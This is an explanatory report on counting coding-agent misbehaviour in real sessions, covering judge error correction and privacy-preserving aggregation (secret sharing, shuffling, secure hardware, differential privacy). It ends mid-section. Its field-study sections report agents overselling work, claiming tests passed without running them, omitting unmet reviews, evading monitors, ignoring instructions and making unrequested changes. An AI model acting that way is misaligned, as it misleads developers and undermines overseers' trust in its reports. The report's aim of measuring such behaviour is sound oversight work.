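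Rates per session also depend on how long sessions are. Tang and colleagues found 0.132 failures per user message when developers worked with an agent inside a code editor and 0.051 when they used one from the command line, a ratio of 2.6. But command-line sessions are longer, with a median of five user messages instead of three. At those lengths, the expected failures per session would be about 0.40 in the editor and 0.26 on the command line, a ratio of about 1.5.

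Counting individual actions instead of sessions can give a very different figure. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that watches coding agents and corrects them when they go astray. Its judge found tool-call failures in 14% of sessions, while in a separate experiment about 5% of individual tool calls failed. The two measures are not quite equivalent, because a session was labelled only if the agent failed repeatedly or ignored the failure.

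Measuring change by a behaviour's share of all failures is even riskier. Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting grew as a share of the failures that Tang and colleagues found, but failures per message fell. The growing share therefore does not by itself show that inaccurate self-reporting became more common.

In the invented design with 10,000 users, the weekly figure depends on how much people use their agents. If a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of sessions, someone with 5 sessions a week has a 0.5% chance of encountering it, and someone with 50 has a 4.9% chance. The figure would therefore rise if people simply used their agents more often. To avoid this, the device could pick one of the week's sessions at random and report only on that. Each user would still send one report, and the result would be much closer to a rate per session, although each of a light user's sessions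 would count for more than each of a heavy user's.

### Four field studies and their rates

Four studies have counted misbehaviour or friction in large collections of real coding-agent sessions. Three are by Transluce, by Tang and colleagues, and by Nanda and colleagues. The fourth is *SWE-chat*, by Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), who also made the SWE-chat collection.

| Study | Sessions | What counts | Judge | Check on the judge | Main rate |
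|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce | About 8,600, from SWE-chat and its own staff | Overselling; monitor evasion | Claude Opus 5 | Staff checked flagged cases by hand; a second model challenged severe verdicts | In SWE-chat, 34.7% of sessions for overselling and 14.7% for evasion |
| Tang and colleagues | 20,574, from public code repositories | A failure to which the developer visibly objected | GPT-5.4 | Two experts reviewed 200 episodes and found 93% genuine | 0.132 episodes per user message in editors, 0.051 on the command line |
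| Baumann and colleagues | Almost 18,000 | A user prompt that corrects the agent, rejects its work or reports a failure | Qwen 3.5 9B | It agreed with human labels on 79 of 100 prompts | About 46% of prompts to Claude Code |
| Nanda and colleagues | About 42,900, from Meta | Ignored instructions, unrequested changes, loops or tool-call failures | Claude Sonnet 4 | At least 80% of flags had to be right | 29.2% of sessions |

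Tang's and Baumann's studies both start from developers' objections, and about two-thirds of Tang's command-line sessions come from an earlier release of SWE-chat. Yet Tang's rate is about 5 per 100 messages and Baumann's is 46. Different definitions probably explain much of this ninefold gap. Baumann's judge labels each prompt separately and counts users who change their minds, such as by deciding to skip the tests after all. Tang's model writes one record per failure, must support it with quotations, and counts only cases in which the agent disobeyed or misunderstood the developer. A second pass then discarded almost half of the 29,896 candidates.

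That second pass depended heavily on its instructions. When Tang and colleagues removed the list of common mistakes from the prompt, the model kept 74% of the candidates instead of 56%. They read 30 of the additional candidates and found that 27 were wrong. Without the list, the count would have been about a third higher, mostly because of errors.

Tang's count leaves out false reports that developers believed. It includes about 3,600 episodes of inaccurate self-reporting, at most 18 per 100 sessions. Transluce flagged overselling in almost twice that share of SWE-chat sessions. Unnoticed false reports probably explain part of the gap, though the samples also differ and Transluce counts small exaggerations.

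SWE-chat also misses some of the worst failures. The logging tool behind it publishes a session only when the developer commits some work, so sessions whose output was abandoned entirely never appear. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if 20% of all sessions were missing for this reason and each scored zero, the average success score would fall from 73 to 59 out of 100.

Meta's 29.2% excludes false claims of success, so an agent that followed instructions and then invented a test result would count as well behaved. Nanda and colleagues built their categories from sessions that developers marked with a "Dislike" button, then looked for the same problems in randomly sampled sessions from five weeks of use. Ignored instructions appeared in 16% of sessions, unrequested changes in 6.6% and loops in 5.2%. The 80% requirement limits false flags but not missed cases. If exactly 80% of the flags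 for ignored instructions were correct, the problem would be real in about 13% of sessions, plus any the judge missed.

### Why these figures cannot rank models

Transluce's judge flagged overselling in 62% of SWE-chat sessions with Claude Haiku 4.5, 40% with Sonnet 4.6, 35% with Opus 4.6 and 17% with Opus 4.7. Transluce warns that these comparisons are unreliable because people use different models for different tasks. The highest and lowest figures are also based on only 37 and 46 sessions.

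Two models that behave identically can have very different measured rates if developers give them different tasks. Suppose both models oversell in 10% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, but 80% of the first model's tasks are easy and 80% of the second's are hard. The measured rates would then be 18% and 42%.

A statistically significant difference between models may still come from differences in the work they were used for. Nanda and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 ignored instructions less often than Sonnet 4.5 (13.2% of sessions against 18.7%) but got stuck in loops more often (3.6% against 2.2%). Neither difference is likely to be due to chance, and both probabilities are very low, but engineers may have used the two models for different work. Tang and colleagues did not compare models. The larger of their two sources did not record which model was running, and Claude models produced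 about 95% of the responses in the other.

Random assignment would solve the problem. To test their steering system, Nanda and colleagues split Meta's live traffic in half for 15 days and switched the system on for one half. Failed tool calls fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. This small difference is credible because the two halves should otherwise have been alike. Willing users in a pooled programme could let software choose between two models at random for each new session. Transluce suggests replaying the same tasks with different models, which would also allow a fair comparison but lose some of the realism of field data.

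### What judge errors do to a rare behaviour

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. Consider a behaviour that occurs in 0.1% of sessions and a judge with 80% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Out of 100,000 sessions:

- 100 contain the behaviour, and the judge flags 80 of them.
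- 99,900 do not, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of them, or 999.

The judge flags 1,079 sessions, or 1.08%, which is more than ten times the true rate. Only about 7% of the flags are right.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the raw rate reported by an imperfect judge is too high for rare behaviours and too low for common ones. For this judge, false positives and false negatives cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%.

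If the organiser knows both error rates, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 removes the bias. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives a short derivation. Flags come from true cases that the judge catches and from non-cases that it gets wrong:

flagged share = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives

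true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.01079 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.00079 / 0.79, which is 0.1%. The formula requires a judge that does better than guessing. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small.

For rare behaviours, the numerator is the larger source of error. If the judge's specificity is 98.9% but the organiser assumes 99%, the judge flags 1.18% of sessions and the corrected rate is 0.23%, more than twice the true rate. If the specificity is 99.1%, the corrected rate is slightly below zero. An error in sensitivity matters much less. If the judge catches 70% of cases instead of 80%, the corrected rate is 0.09%.

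An organiser would therefore need to know the specificity extremely well. Under Lee and colleagues' variance formula, estimating the corrected rate to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 240,000 labelled non-cases, even if the judge could read unlimited sessions. Real calibration sets are far smaller. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, using 164 labelled pairs. The model correctly rejected 91 of the 94 pairs that were not similar, so its rate of false flags could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 9%. That uncertainty may be acceptable for a common behaviour, but it would make the estimate useless for a behaviour that occurs in one session in a thousand.

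Low sensitivity is also a problem. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge used on transaction agents in production caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present. In one test it flagged nothing. The correction cannot help in that case because there are no flags to scale up, so the number of defects remains almost entirely unknown.

The paper also cautions that the error rates must apply to the same unit as the count, which matters a great deal for weekly reports. If a user has 20 sessions a week and the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions, an unaffected user has an 18% chance of at least one false flag, assuming the errors are independent. About 2% of users with that many sessions would really have encountered the behaviour. Reporting on one random session a week avoids this build-up of false flags.

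### Checking the judge without reading everyone's transcripts

Someone has to measure how often the judge is wrong, but nobody is allowed to read most of the sessions. Users can do part of the checking. When the judge flags a session, the device can show its owner the agent's claim next to the relevant part of the log, ask whether the flag is right, and include only the answer in its report.

Checking a random sample of flags also requires far fewer labels than checking ordinary sessions. The true rate equals the flagged share times the share of flags that are correct, divided by the sensitivity. In the example, if users checked 400 randomly chosen flags, they would confirm about 30. If the sensitivity is known to be 80%, the estimated range for the true rate would be roughly 0.07% to 0.13%. These 400 checks would give a slightly more precise estimate than 240,000 labelled non-cases, because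 they cover only flagged sessions, where all the false flags are.

Users may mislabel cases because they click through without looking or don't want to admit that an agent fooled them. Some cases are also hard for experts. In Baumann and colleagues' study, two trained annotators agreed on whether a prompt was pushback in 85 of 90 cases, but Tang's two annotators agreed on how much damage a failure had done only 71% of the time. If two careful people can't apply a definition the same way, the organiser should rewrite it before measuring the judge's accuracy.

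Users also can't find the cases the judge missed by checking flags. In the example, the 98,921 unflagged sessions contain 20 missed cases, so users would have to read about 5,000 of them to find one. Planted cases are a better way to measure sensitivity. An organiser could take sessions that volunteers have shared, in which the agent ran the tests and truthfully said so, and delete every trace of the test run. The agent's claim then has no support, so the judge should flag it. If the judge flagged 160 out of 200 such transcripts, its sensitivity would be between about 74% and 86%, which is precise enough for this purpose.

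Planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones, though, which would make the estimate too high. Parikh's laboratory runs include false claims that agents really made, with command logs as proof, but the tasks were artificial. A sensible organiser would use both kinds and check whether the judge does equally well on each.

Public sessions let anyone check and dispute the labels. They are useful early on, for writing a definition and finding borderline cases. But about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from a single repository, which belongs to the company that makes the logging tool, and private business code may produce different errors. Volunteers can partly fill that gap by letting researchers read whole private sessions, but they will probably hold back the most sensitive ones. Even a good result on their sessions therefore does not establish the judge's specificity to a tenth of a percentage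 point.

### Which judge to run, and when to change it

A small judge can run on the user's device, so the transcript never has to leave it, while a large one usually needs a server. Baumann and colleagues compared several models on 100 prompts and found that GPT-5.4 was right about pushback 83% of the time, compared with 79% for Qwen 3.5 9B, which is small enough to run on a good personal computer. They chose Qwen because each judgement required reading the whole conversation so far, which made GPT-5.4 expensive. They also warn other researchers not to take the labels at face value.

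A difference of four prompts in a hundred is too small to show that the larger model is better. But pushback is fairly easy to recognise from what the user writes. Transluce found that lies of omission, such as calling work ready to merge without mentioning that a required review never happened, were hard to spot because the judge had to check the whole transcript. Larger judges could do it, but a small judge might miss most cases of a behaviour like that.

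For some questions, ordinary software can do part of the labelling. A program can search the log for test commands, so the small judge only has to decide whether the agent claimed that the tests had passed. The program would need a good list of commands, since projects run their tests in many different ways.

Alternatively, the small judge could screen every session and a larger one could review only the flags. Transluce did something similar with severe cases, asking GPT-5.6 Sol to make the best argument that the agent had done nothing wrong and then decide whether the verdict should stand. If a second judge kept 90% of the true flags in the example and removed 90% of the false ones, 72 true and 100 false flags would remain, and 42% of the flags would be right instead of 7%. Only about 1% of sessions would have to leave the device, but these would include most of the embarrassing ones. Users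 would have to agree to this, or the server would need secure hardware, which hides data from the machine's operator. The provider whose agent ran the session has already seen the text, but it would have a conflict of interest in judging its own product.

Another advantage of a small judge with downloadable weights is that the organiser can keep exactly the same version for years, whereas a company can change or retire a model that it hosts. Even an improvement to the judge can look like a change in the agents. If a new version raised the specificity from 99% to 99.5%, the flagged share in the example would fall from 1.08% to 0.58% with no change in the agents' behaviour.

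A frozen judge's error rates can still change, because a new agent may phrase its claims differently or use tools the judge has never seen. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing one set of error rates across models assumes the judge errs equally often on each. The organiser should therefore repeat the flag checks and planted cases whenever a widely used new agent comes out.

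When the judge needs replacing, both versions can run on the same sessions for a few weeks. The organiser can publish both figures for that period, so readers can see how much of the change came from replacing the judge. A change to the written definition can be handled in a similar way. If the organiser decides in March that a self-corrected claim no longer counts, devices that still hold their old transcripts could also apply the new rule to January and February.

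## Choosing who may see individual reports

After the judge has run, each device has one yes or no to send, and someone has to add up the answers. An organiser can choose among five designs, which differ mainly in who could read an individual answer. This section compares them using the invented study in which 412 of 10,000 users had an agent that claimed tests had passed without running them. One of the 412 is a developer called Ruth, so her device has a yes to report.

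Two precautions make sense in every design. First, Ruth's device should report every week, even when the answer is no, because otherwise the arrival of a report would reveal the answer. Geoghegan, Patton and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *Distributed Aggregation Protocol for Privacy Preserving Measurement*, a proposed internet standard for private counting. Second, outsiders should check the program that runs on her device. It can read her transcripts, so a dishonest organiser could make it upload them, and no method of adding up the answers would prevent that.

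### One trusted server

In the simplest design, Ruth's device encrypts her yes and sends it to the organiser's server. The server decrypts it, adds it to the other answers and adds central noise once to the total. The encryption keeps out eavesdroppers on the network but not the operator, who can see that Ruth answered yes. A dishonest operator could keep a list of everyone's answers, sell it to an employer or leave out the noise. An intruder on the server could steal the same list. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh (2017) warn in *Prio* that intelligence agencies may also want such stores of private data.

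Participants therefore have to trust both the operator's honesty and its security. This design gives the most accurate total, and one competent programmer could build it. Devices that drop out cause no technical trouble, because if only 9,700 report, the server divides the total by 9,700.

Many developers would probably accept this for a question about unrun tests, since a yes reveals little about the developer. But they might not if asked whether their agent had sent a client's file to the wrong person.

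### Noise on the device

With local noise, Ruth doesn't have to trust the operator. Her device flips her answer with a fixed probability, say 25%, before sending it, a technique called randomised response. Users whose true answer is yes send a yes 75% of the time, and users whose true answer is no send one 25% of the time. The server should receive about 2,706 yes answers, of which 309 are true and 2,397 are flipped noes. If everyone's true answer were no, it would receive about 2,500. Dividing the difference of 206 by 0.5 (75% minus 25%) gives an estimate of 412 users whose true answer is yes.

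The operator still sees what Ruth's device sent but learns little from any one report. A single yes raises the chance that her agent made a false claim from about 4% to 11%. Repeated reports reveal more if her true answer stays the same and her device draws fresh noise each time. Seven yes answers in ten weeks would raise the chance to 78%.

The main drawback is lower accuracy. The estimate of 412 would typically be off by about 87, while noise added centrally for similar privacy protection would change it by about one. Flipping fewer answers makes the estimate more accurate but reveals more about each person. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh give an example with more flipping, in which a million phones report whether they have a sensitive app and flip the answer 49% of the time. If 1% of the phones have the app, then about a third of the time the company collecting the reports will wrongly conclude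 that none do.

Each device adds noise to its own report, so a device that drops out only makes the sample smaller. Local noise works best for measuring common behaviours in very large populations. It would be a poor choice for detecting a rare behaviour among a few thousand volunteers.

### A shuffler between the devices and the server

A shuffler separates answers from the people who sent them. Ruth's device encrypts her answer so that only the aggregator can read it, then sends it to a shuffler run by a different organisation. The shuffler waits for a large batch, removes network addresses and other identifying details, mixes up the order and passes the batch on. The organisation running the shuffler can tell that Ruth took part but can't read her answer, and the aggregator can read the answers without knowing who sent them.

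Each device still adds some local noise, but much less than before. If every device reports the true answer 96% of the time and the result of a coin toss otherwise, about 200 yes answers in the batch will come from coin tosses. Even someone who knew everyone else's true answer could not reliably tell from the total whether Ruth's was yes. The estimate would typically be off by about 15, compared with 87 under purely local noise.

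This design fails if the shuffler and the aggregator work together. They could connect Ruth's name to her answer, which has so little noise that a yes would be true about 68% of the time.

Dropouts also matter more, because the coin tosses that hide Ruth's answer come from other people's devices. A batch of 1,000 reports would contain only about 20 random yes answers, so the shuffler should hold back small batches.

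A proxy that forwards each report immediately protects privacy less than a shuffler, because the aggregator may be able to match reports to people by their timing. Geoghegan and colleagues include such proxies as an option, but warn that a report's timestamp can still help to identify its sender and suggest making the timestamp less precise.

### Splitting each report between two servers

Secret sharing lets two servers compute an exact total although neither can read a single answer. Ruth's device splits her answer into two numbers that look random and sends one to each server. The arithmetic works like a clock that returns to 0 after 100, so 102 counts as 1. (This is called arithmetic modulo 101.) Her device picks a random number, 37, for server A. It sends server B the number that brings the sum to 1, which is 65, because 37 + 65 = 102. Two other users do the same:

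| User | True answer | Share for server A | Share for server B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 1 | 37 | 65 |
| Second user | 0 | 88 | 13 |
| Third user | 1 | 12 | 90 |
| Sum on the clock | 2 | 36 | 67 |

Server A adds its column and gets 137, or 36 on the clock. Server B gets 168, or 67. Neither number is informative by itself, but they add up to 103, or 2 on the clock, which is the correct number of yes answers. Server A can't work out Ruth's answer from the 37 it holds for her. Her answer is yes if B holds 65 and no if B holds 64, and A has no information about which is more likely. The clock must have more positions than there are users, or a large total would wrap around to a small one.

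Ruth's answer stays private as long as one of the two server operators is honest. If both pool their shares, they can read every answer. The total is reliable only if both are honest, because either could falsify their server's sum and change the result by any amount.

Prio, the system that Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh built on this idea, adds no noise by default. Geoghegan and colleagues suggest that each server add its own noise to its sum before releasing it. The total then contains noise from both servers and stays protected even if one server adds none.

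If a device never reports, the servers can still total the other reports, but if its report reaches only one server, the total will be wrong. If B had missed the third user's share in the table, the combined sum would have been 13 instead of 2. To prevent this, the device in Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol sends both shares to one server, the leader, and encrypts the other server's share so that the leader can't read it. The servers also check that they have counted the same reports before releasing a total. If one server shuts down permanently, the other server's sum is useless.

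A dishonest leader could also learn Ruth's answer by filling a batch with 99 fake reports, all of them "no", and adding only hers. The total would then be her answer, and the batch would still satisfy a rule requiring at least 100 reports. The noise makes this attack much less informative, and requiring participants to log in makes fake reports harder to create.

### How the servers reject a report of 1,000

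Since neither server can read a report, a cheating device could split the number 1,000 instead of 0 or 1. Its shares would look as random as Ruth's, and the total would rise by 1,000. Prio prevents this by making every device attach a proof that its number is allowed.

*Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions*, or VDAF (Barnes, Cook and colleagues, 2026), specifies an updated version of Prio. For a yes-or-no count, a later draft (Barnes, *VDAF*, 2026) requires that a value x satisfy x² − x = 0, which is true only if x is 0 or 1. A value of 1,000 fails because the result is 999,000.

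The servers can't compute x² by themselves, because squaring the sum of two shares involves multiplying one server's share by the other's. The device therefore does the multiplication and the servers check it. Here is a simplified version for Ruth, whose x is 1, on the same clock:

1. Her device picks two random numbers, say 20 and 7. It defines a straight line f that equals 20 at position 0 and x at position 1, and a line g that equals 7 at position 0 and x at position 1.
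2. It multiplies the lines to get a curve h. At position 1, h equals x times x.
3. It splits the two random numbers and the description of h into shares, and sends one set to each server.
4. Each server calculates its share of h − x at position 1. The servers add these shares and check that the sum is 0.
5. The servers choose another position, say 5, and combine their shares of f, g and h there. They get 26, 78 and 8. On the clock, 26 × 78 is 8, so h really is the product of the two lines.

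These checks reveal nothing about whether Ruth said yes or no. The sum in step 4 is 0 either way. The random numbers from step 1 hide her answer in step 5, so the values 26 and 78 would have been just as likely if she had said no.

Suppose a device sends 1,000 on a much larger clock, where 1,000 has its own place. If the device calculates h correctly, step 4 gives 999,000 and the servers reject the report. It could instead forge an h that equals 1,000 at position 1, which would pass step 4. But the forged curve differs from the true product of the lines, and two such curves can meet at no more than two positions. The device would have to guess which of the roughly 18 quintillion positions on the specification's clock the servers will test. The servers must keep the key that determines this position secret from the devices, because a device that knew the key could forge a proof.

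The proof shows only that a report is allowed, so a dishonest user can still send a false yes. Each false yes adds just one to the total.

Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh tested Prio on five servers around the world. It ran 5.7 times slower than a system with no privacy protection, while a system using an older kind of proof ran 267 times slower. Each submission of 434 true-or-false answers took the user's device 26 milliseconds to compute and the servers less than two milliseconds to process. A weekly yes or no would need very little computing. Finding two organisations that participants trust not to collude would probably be harder than providing the computing power.

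### Where the standards stand

Two detailed specifications, DAP and VDAF, describe how to build a two-server system, although neither was final in late October 2026. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet, is working on DAP, Geoghegan and colleagues' protocol for how devices and servers exchange messages. DAP relies on VDAF for the mathematics.

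The twentieth draft of DAP came out on 21 October. Its working group had reached consensus but was still waiting for a write-up. The draft's status page also listed unresolved issues and a referenced document that was not ready. The group had planned to submit the protocol for approval in December 2023.

VDAF comes from the Internet Research Task Force (IRTF), the IETF's sister organisation for research. According to the IRTF's page on *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (2026), a final call for comments in June and July raised no major concerns, and the vote on publication opened on 18 October. VDAF will be an informational document rather than a formal standard.

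An organiser doesn't have to wait for either, since VDAF already has open-source implementations, including one from the internet company Cloudflare. But new drafts often break compatibility with older ones, so both servers and all the devices need to use the same draft version.

### Secure hardware

Secure hardware replaces the second organisation with a special processor. The processor encrypts the program's memory so that the machine's operator can't read it, and it signs a statement identifying the program. Ruth's device compares this statement with the published code before sending anything. If they match, the device encrypts her answer with a key that only that program can use. The program sums the answers, adds central noise and releases the result.

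Ruth then has to trust the company that made the chip, and someone competent needs to have read the code. The operator learns only that she sent a report, unless it can break the chip's protection or conspire with the company that made it.

*Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's version, Papaya. Its protected program, which runs on Intel chips, only sums the reports, removes small groups and adds noise, so outsiders can audit it more easily. Analysts can also choose to have the devices add the noise. Each device can refuse a question whose privacy settings are too weak. It sends everything in one message, so a phone that goes offline doesn't hold up the others. Meta tested the system on nearly 100 million Android devices, and analysts can get results within a day of asking a question.

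Papaya suits a study in which a small judge has already marked the sessions on each user's device. Secure hardware can also run the judge, and Google has built such a system.

### Google's Recorder system

Recorder is an app for Google's Pixel phones that transcribes and summarises speech. Its developers wanted to know what people use it for, such as reminders or business meetings, without reading anyone's transcripts. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) and *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) describe the system Google put into production. In this system, the phone uploads whole transcripts instead of yes-or-no reports.

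1. The user turns on a setting called "Improve for everyone", which allows the phone to upload some transcripts.
2. The phone gets an encryption key from a key service, which itself runs in secure hardware. It first checks that the service's software appears in a public log.
3. The phone encrypts the transcript and attaches an access policy. The policy lists the programs that may process the transcript, the privacy settings they must use and how many times they may use it. The policy must also appear in the public log.
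4. The key service releases the decryption key only to programs that match the policy and are running in secure hardware.
5. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, reads one transcript at a time and assigns it a topic. The software then resets the model completely, so that nothing carries over to the next transcript.
6. Another program counts the topics, adds noise and releases a histogram with ε = 1, a guarantee that in Cheu and colleagues' account covers each upload. Google's analysts see only this histogram.

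The public log prevents Google from showing auditors one program while giving some phones another. Anyone can rebuild the privacy-critical programs from their published source code and compare them with the log. Most users will never do this, so they rely on outside experts to check each new version.

The phone can be offline while the servers work, because the encrypted transcript is already in storage. Nobody can decrypt the transcript after the upload keys expire, but Google can't prove that the keys expire on time because the hardware has no fully trustworthy clock.

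*Confidential Federated Computations* (Eichner, Ramage and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier version of the system and explains how a dishonest operator might attack such a system. The operator could repeat an analysis to average out the noise, or run it with and without a certain user. The key service therefore keeps a record of which uploads the programs have already used. Restarting the service to erase this record would also erase the decryption keys, which are in the same memory.

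The operator could also add fake phones, and the system does nothing to keep them out. It relies on the noise to protect a real user even if every other upload is fake. Cheu and colleagues describe an attack that the design has to prevent. The system sets the amount of noise partly from the 83rd percentile of the number of categories per upload. Suppose an attacker surrounds Alice's upload with 82 fakes that each fall into one category and 17 that each fall into two. If Alice's upload also falls into one or two categories, the 83rd percentile equals her number, and the amount of noise would reveal it. Google prevents this by calculating the percentile with differential privacy as well.

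Side channels are a more serious gap. They reveal information without anyone breaking the encryption, for example through the length of an encrypted file, the time a program takes or the pattern in which it uses memory. An unusually long agent session might be recognisable from its file size alone. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet prevent such leaks. Eichner and colleagues also leave out flaws in the processors and attacks by people with physical access to the machines. Lagzdin and Ramage make their guarantee subject to "known weaknesses" in current secure hardware. A company that runs its own data centre has the physical access that some of these attacks need, so the system protects reports much better from a curious analyst than from a company determined to read them.

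The access policy also doesn't fix the question that Gemma answers. Google can change the question often because the noise protects individuals whatever is asked. That is convenient for analysts, but a volunteer who agreed to a study of unrun tests might object if the organiser started asking whether people use agents for a second job. A pooled programme should therefore publish every question in advance, or include it in the policy so that devices can refuse.

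Using the system to judge agents would be harder than using it to sort recordings by topic. Tandon reports in *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* that Google's production jobs run only on CPUs, with the 4-billion-parameter model and up to about 100,000 inputs in a batch. Speed and memory make it significantly harder to use models with more than 20 billion parameters, and Google plans to add GPUs. Judging whether an agent lied by omission might well require a model that large.

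Tandon's example also includes a category, recordings of encounters with aliens, that is too rare to release. Such rarity is a problem when the system has to discover the categories from the data, but the system can also work with a list fixed in advance. An organiser who wants to count a rare behaviour should therefore name it beforehand.

### What a volunteer group could run

For a first study with a harmless question, a volunteer group could reasonably ask a university to run one trusted server. The group would learn whether its judge works and whether people stay in the study. It could publish the code and delete individual reports every week, though participants would have to trust that the deletion happened.

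Two servers seem best for sensitive questions. The group could run one and ask an independent non-profit or university to run the other. DAP allows the organisation that receives the results to run one of them. The servers should have separate staff and preferably separate hosting companies, since a company hosting both might be able to read both sets of shares. The judge would still have to be small enough to run on users' devices.

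Google has published its code, and cloud companies rent out secure hardware, so a volunteer group could in principle build something like the Recorder system. But the group would need specialists to adapt the code and keep it secure, and outsiders willing to audit each version. The effort is probably worthwhile only if the judge is too large to run on users' devices.

| Design | Who must be honest to keep Ruth's answer private | Where the noise enters | Main cost | Suitability for a volunteer group |
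|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | The operator | Once, in the total | Little money, but a great deal of trust | Good for a first study with a harmless question |
| Local noise | Nobody beyond her own device | In every report | Much less accurate totals | Poor, unless the group is very large and the behaviour common |
| Shuffler | Either the shuffler or the aggregator | A little in every report | A second operator and large batches | Possible with a reliable partner |
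| Secret sharing | At least one of the two servers | In each server's sum | A second operator and more complex software | Best for sensitive yes-or-no questions |
| Secure hardware | The chip maker, and the operator as far as known flaws and physical attacks are concerned | Usually in the total, inside the protected program | Specialist staff, suitable machines and outside audits | Difficult, but useful if the judge needs a server |

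## Setting the privacy guarantee and the number of users

After choosing a design, an organiser must decide how strong the privacy guarantee should be, what it should cover and how many users to recruit. Suppose that 10,000 users each report whether their agent claimed this week that tests had passed when it had not run them, and that the true share among all agent users is 1%. Suppose also that the judge makes no mistakes and the users are a representative sample. Real studies don't fully meet either assumption, and recruiting more users doesn't fix this.

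On average, 100 of the 10,000 users will have a yes to report. The number varies with who is in the pool, and its standard deviation is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10 users, which is 0.10 percentage points. This sampling error would exist even if everyone published their transcripts.

### Noise added once to the total

Aggregators usually add Laplace noise to a single count. Values near zero are the most likely, and the probability of a value z is proportional to e^(−ε|z|). Suppose the total is 100 with Ruth's yes and 99 without it. To publish a figure t, the aggregator must draw noise of t − 100 in the first case and t − 99 in the second. These values differ by one, so their probabilities differ by a factor of at most e^ε. This is true for every t, so the procedure satisfies differential privacy with δ = 0.

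The standard deviation of this noise is √2/ε. With ε = 1, it is 1.4 users, or 0.014 percentage points. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the total error rises only from 0.0995 to 0.1005 points. About 200 extra users would offset this increase. If two servers each add their own noise, the standard deviation is 2 users, which is still small.

An organiser could therefore offer much stronger privacy on a single question. The noise would stay below the sampling error until ε fell to about 0.14.

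### Noise added by every device

Randomised response is older than differential privacy. *Production of Categorical Data Verifying Differential Privacy* (2022) credits it to Warner, who proposed it for surveys with embarrassing questions. In the earlier example, where each answer has a 25% chance of being flipped, someone whose true answer is yes is three times as likely to report yes as someone whose true answer is no, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

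For any other ε, the device reports the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability q:

p = e^ε / (1 + e^ε), q = 1 / (1 + e^ε)

The ratio p/q is exactly e^ε, so each report satisfies the definition by itself, before it leaves the device. With ε = 1, the device reports the true value 73.1% of the time.

The correction for false answers works as before. Let n be the number of users, T the number whose true answer is yes, and I the number of yes reports that arrive. On average, I is Tp + (n − T)q, which is nq + T(p − q). Solving for T gives the estimator in *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation via Joint Randomized Response* (2025):

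estimated T = (I − nq) / (p − q)

Every report has a variance of pq, whether the true answer is yes or no. The variance of I is therefore npq, and dividing by (p − q)² gives the variance of the estimate:

npq / (p − q)² = n × e^ε / (e^ε − 1)²

If nobody's agent had made a false claim, the aggregator would expect 2,689 yes reports. With 100 true cases, it would expect 2,736. The random false answers alone give this count a standard deviation of about 44, so the increase of about 46 reports is barely larger than the noise. After correcting for the false answers, the estimate has a standard error of 96 users, or 0.96 percentage points, when the true rate is 1%. The estimate would be below zero about one time in seven.

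The organiser would need about 940,000 users to reduce this error to 0.10 points, the error of the study without noise. A better local method would not help much. *Distributed Differential Privacy via Shuffling* (Cheu, Smith and colleagues, 2018) cites proofs that any local method for adding up yes-or-no answers has an error of at least the order of √n/ε, while central noise has an error of the order of 1/ε whatever the number of users. The paper also notes that, until then, only companies with billions of users, such as Apple and Google, had used the local approach.

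### Where shuffling falls

A shuffler brings the error much closer to that of central noise. Cheu, Smith and colleagues show that a shuffled yes-or-no count has an error of order √(ln(1/δ))/ε, which does not grow with the number of users.

Feldman, McMillan and Talwar (2020), in *Hiding Among the Clones*, give a formula that an organiser can use directly. Let ε₀ be the guarantee that each device provides by itself. After shuffling, the guarantee for the whole batch is at most

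ε = ln(1 + (e^ε₀ − 1)/(e^ε₀ + 1) × (8√(e^ε₀ × ln(4/δ))/√n + 8e^ε₀/n))

The "clones" in the title come from the proof. Each other user's report has an e^(−ε₀) chance of being a clone, which is a random answer that looks just like a report Ruth could have sent. With 10,000 users, δ at one in a million and a target of ε = 1, the formula allows an ε₀ of about 3.5. Each device then reports the true answer 97% of the time, and Ruth's answer is mixed with roughly 300 clones.

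The noise amounts to 18 users, and with sampling error included, the estimate is typically off by 0.20 points. Feldman and colleagues provide a program that computes a tighter guarantee, so the noise needed is probably somewhat smaller.

The n in the formula should be the smallest number of honest users the organiser can count on, because fake reports may contain no randomness to help conceal honest users' answers. If the shuffler and the aggregator work together, only the ε₀ of 3.5 still protects Ruth. A yes from her device would then raise the probability that her true answer is yes from 1% to 25%.

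Other shuffled methods are even more accurate. *Pure Differentially Private Summation from Anonymous Messages* (2020) describes one that needs no δ and whose error depends only on ε. Each device has to send several one-bit messages instead of one, and the number it sends grows with the logarithm of the number of users.

### Detecting a change between two model versions

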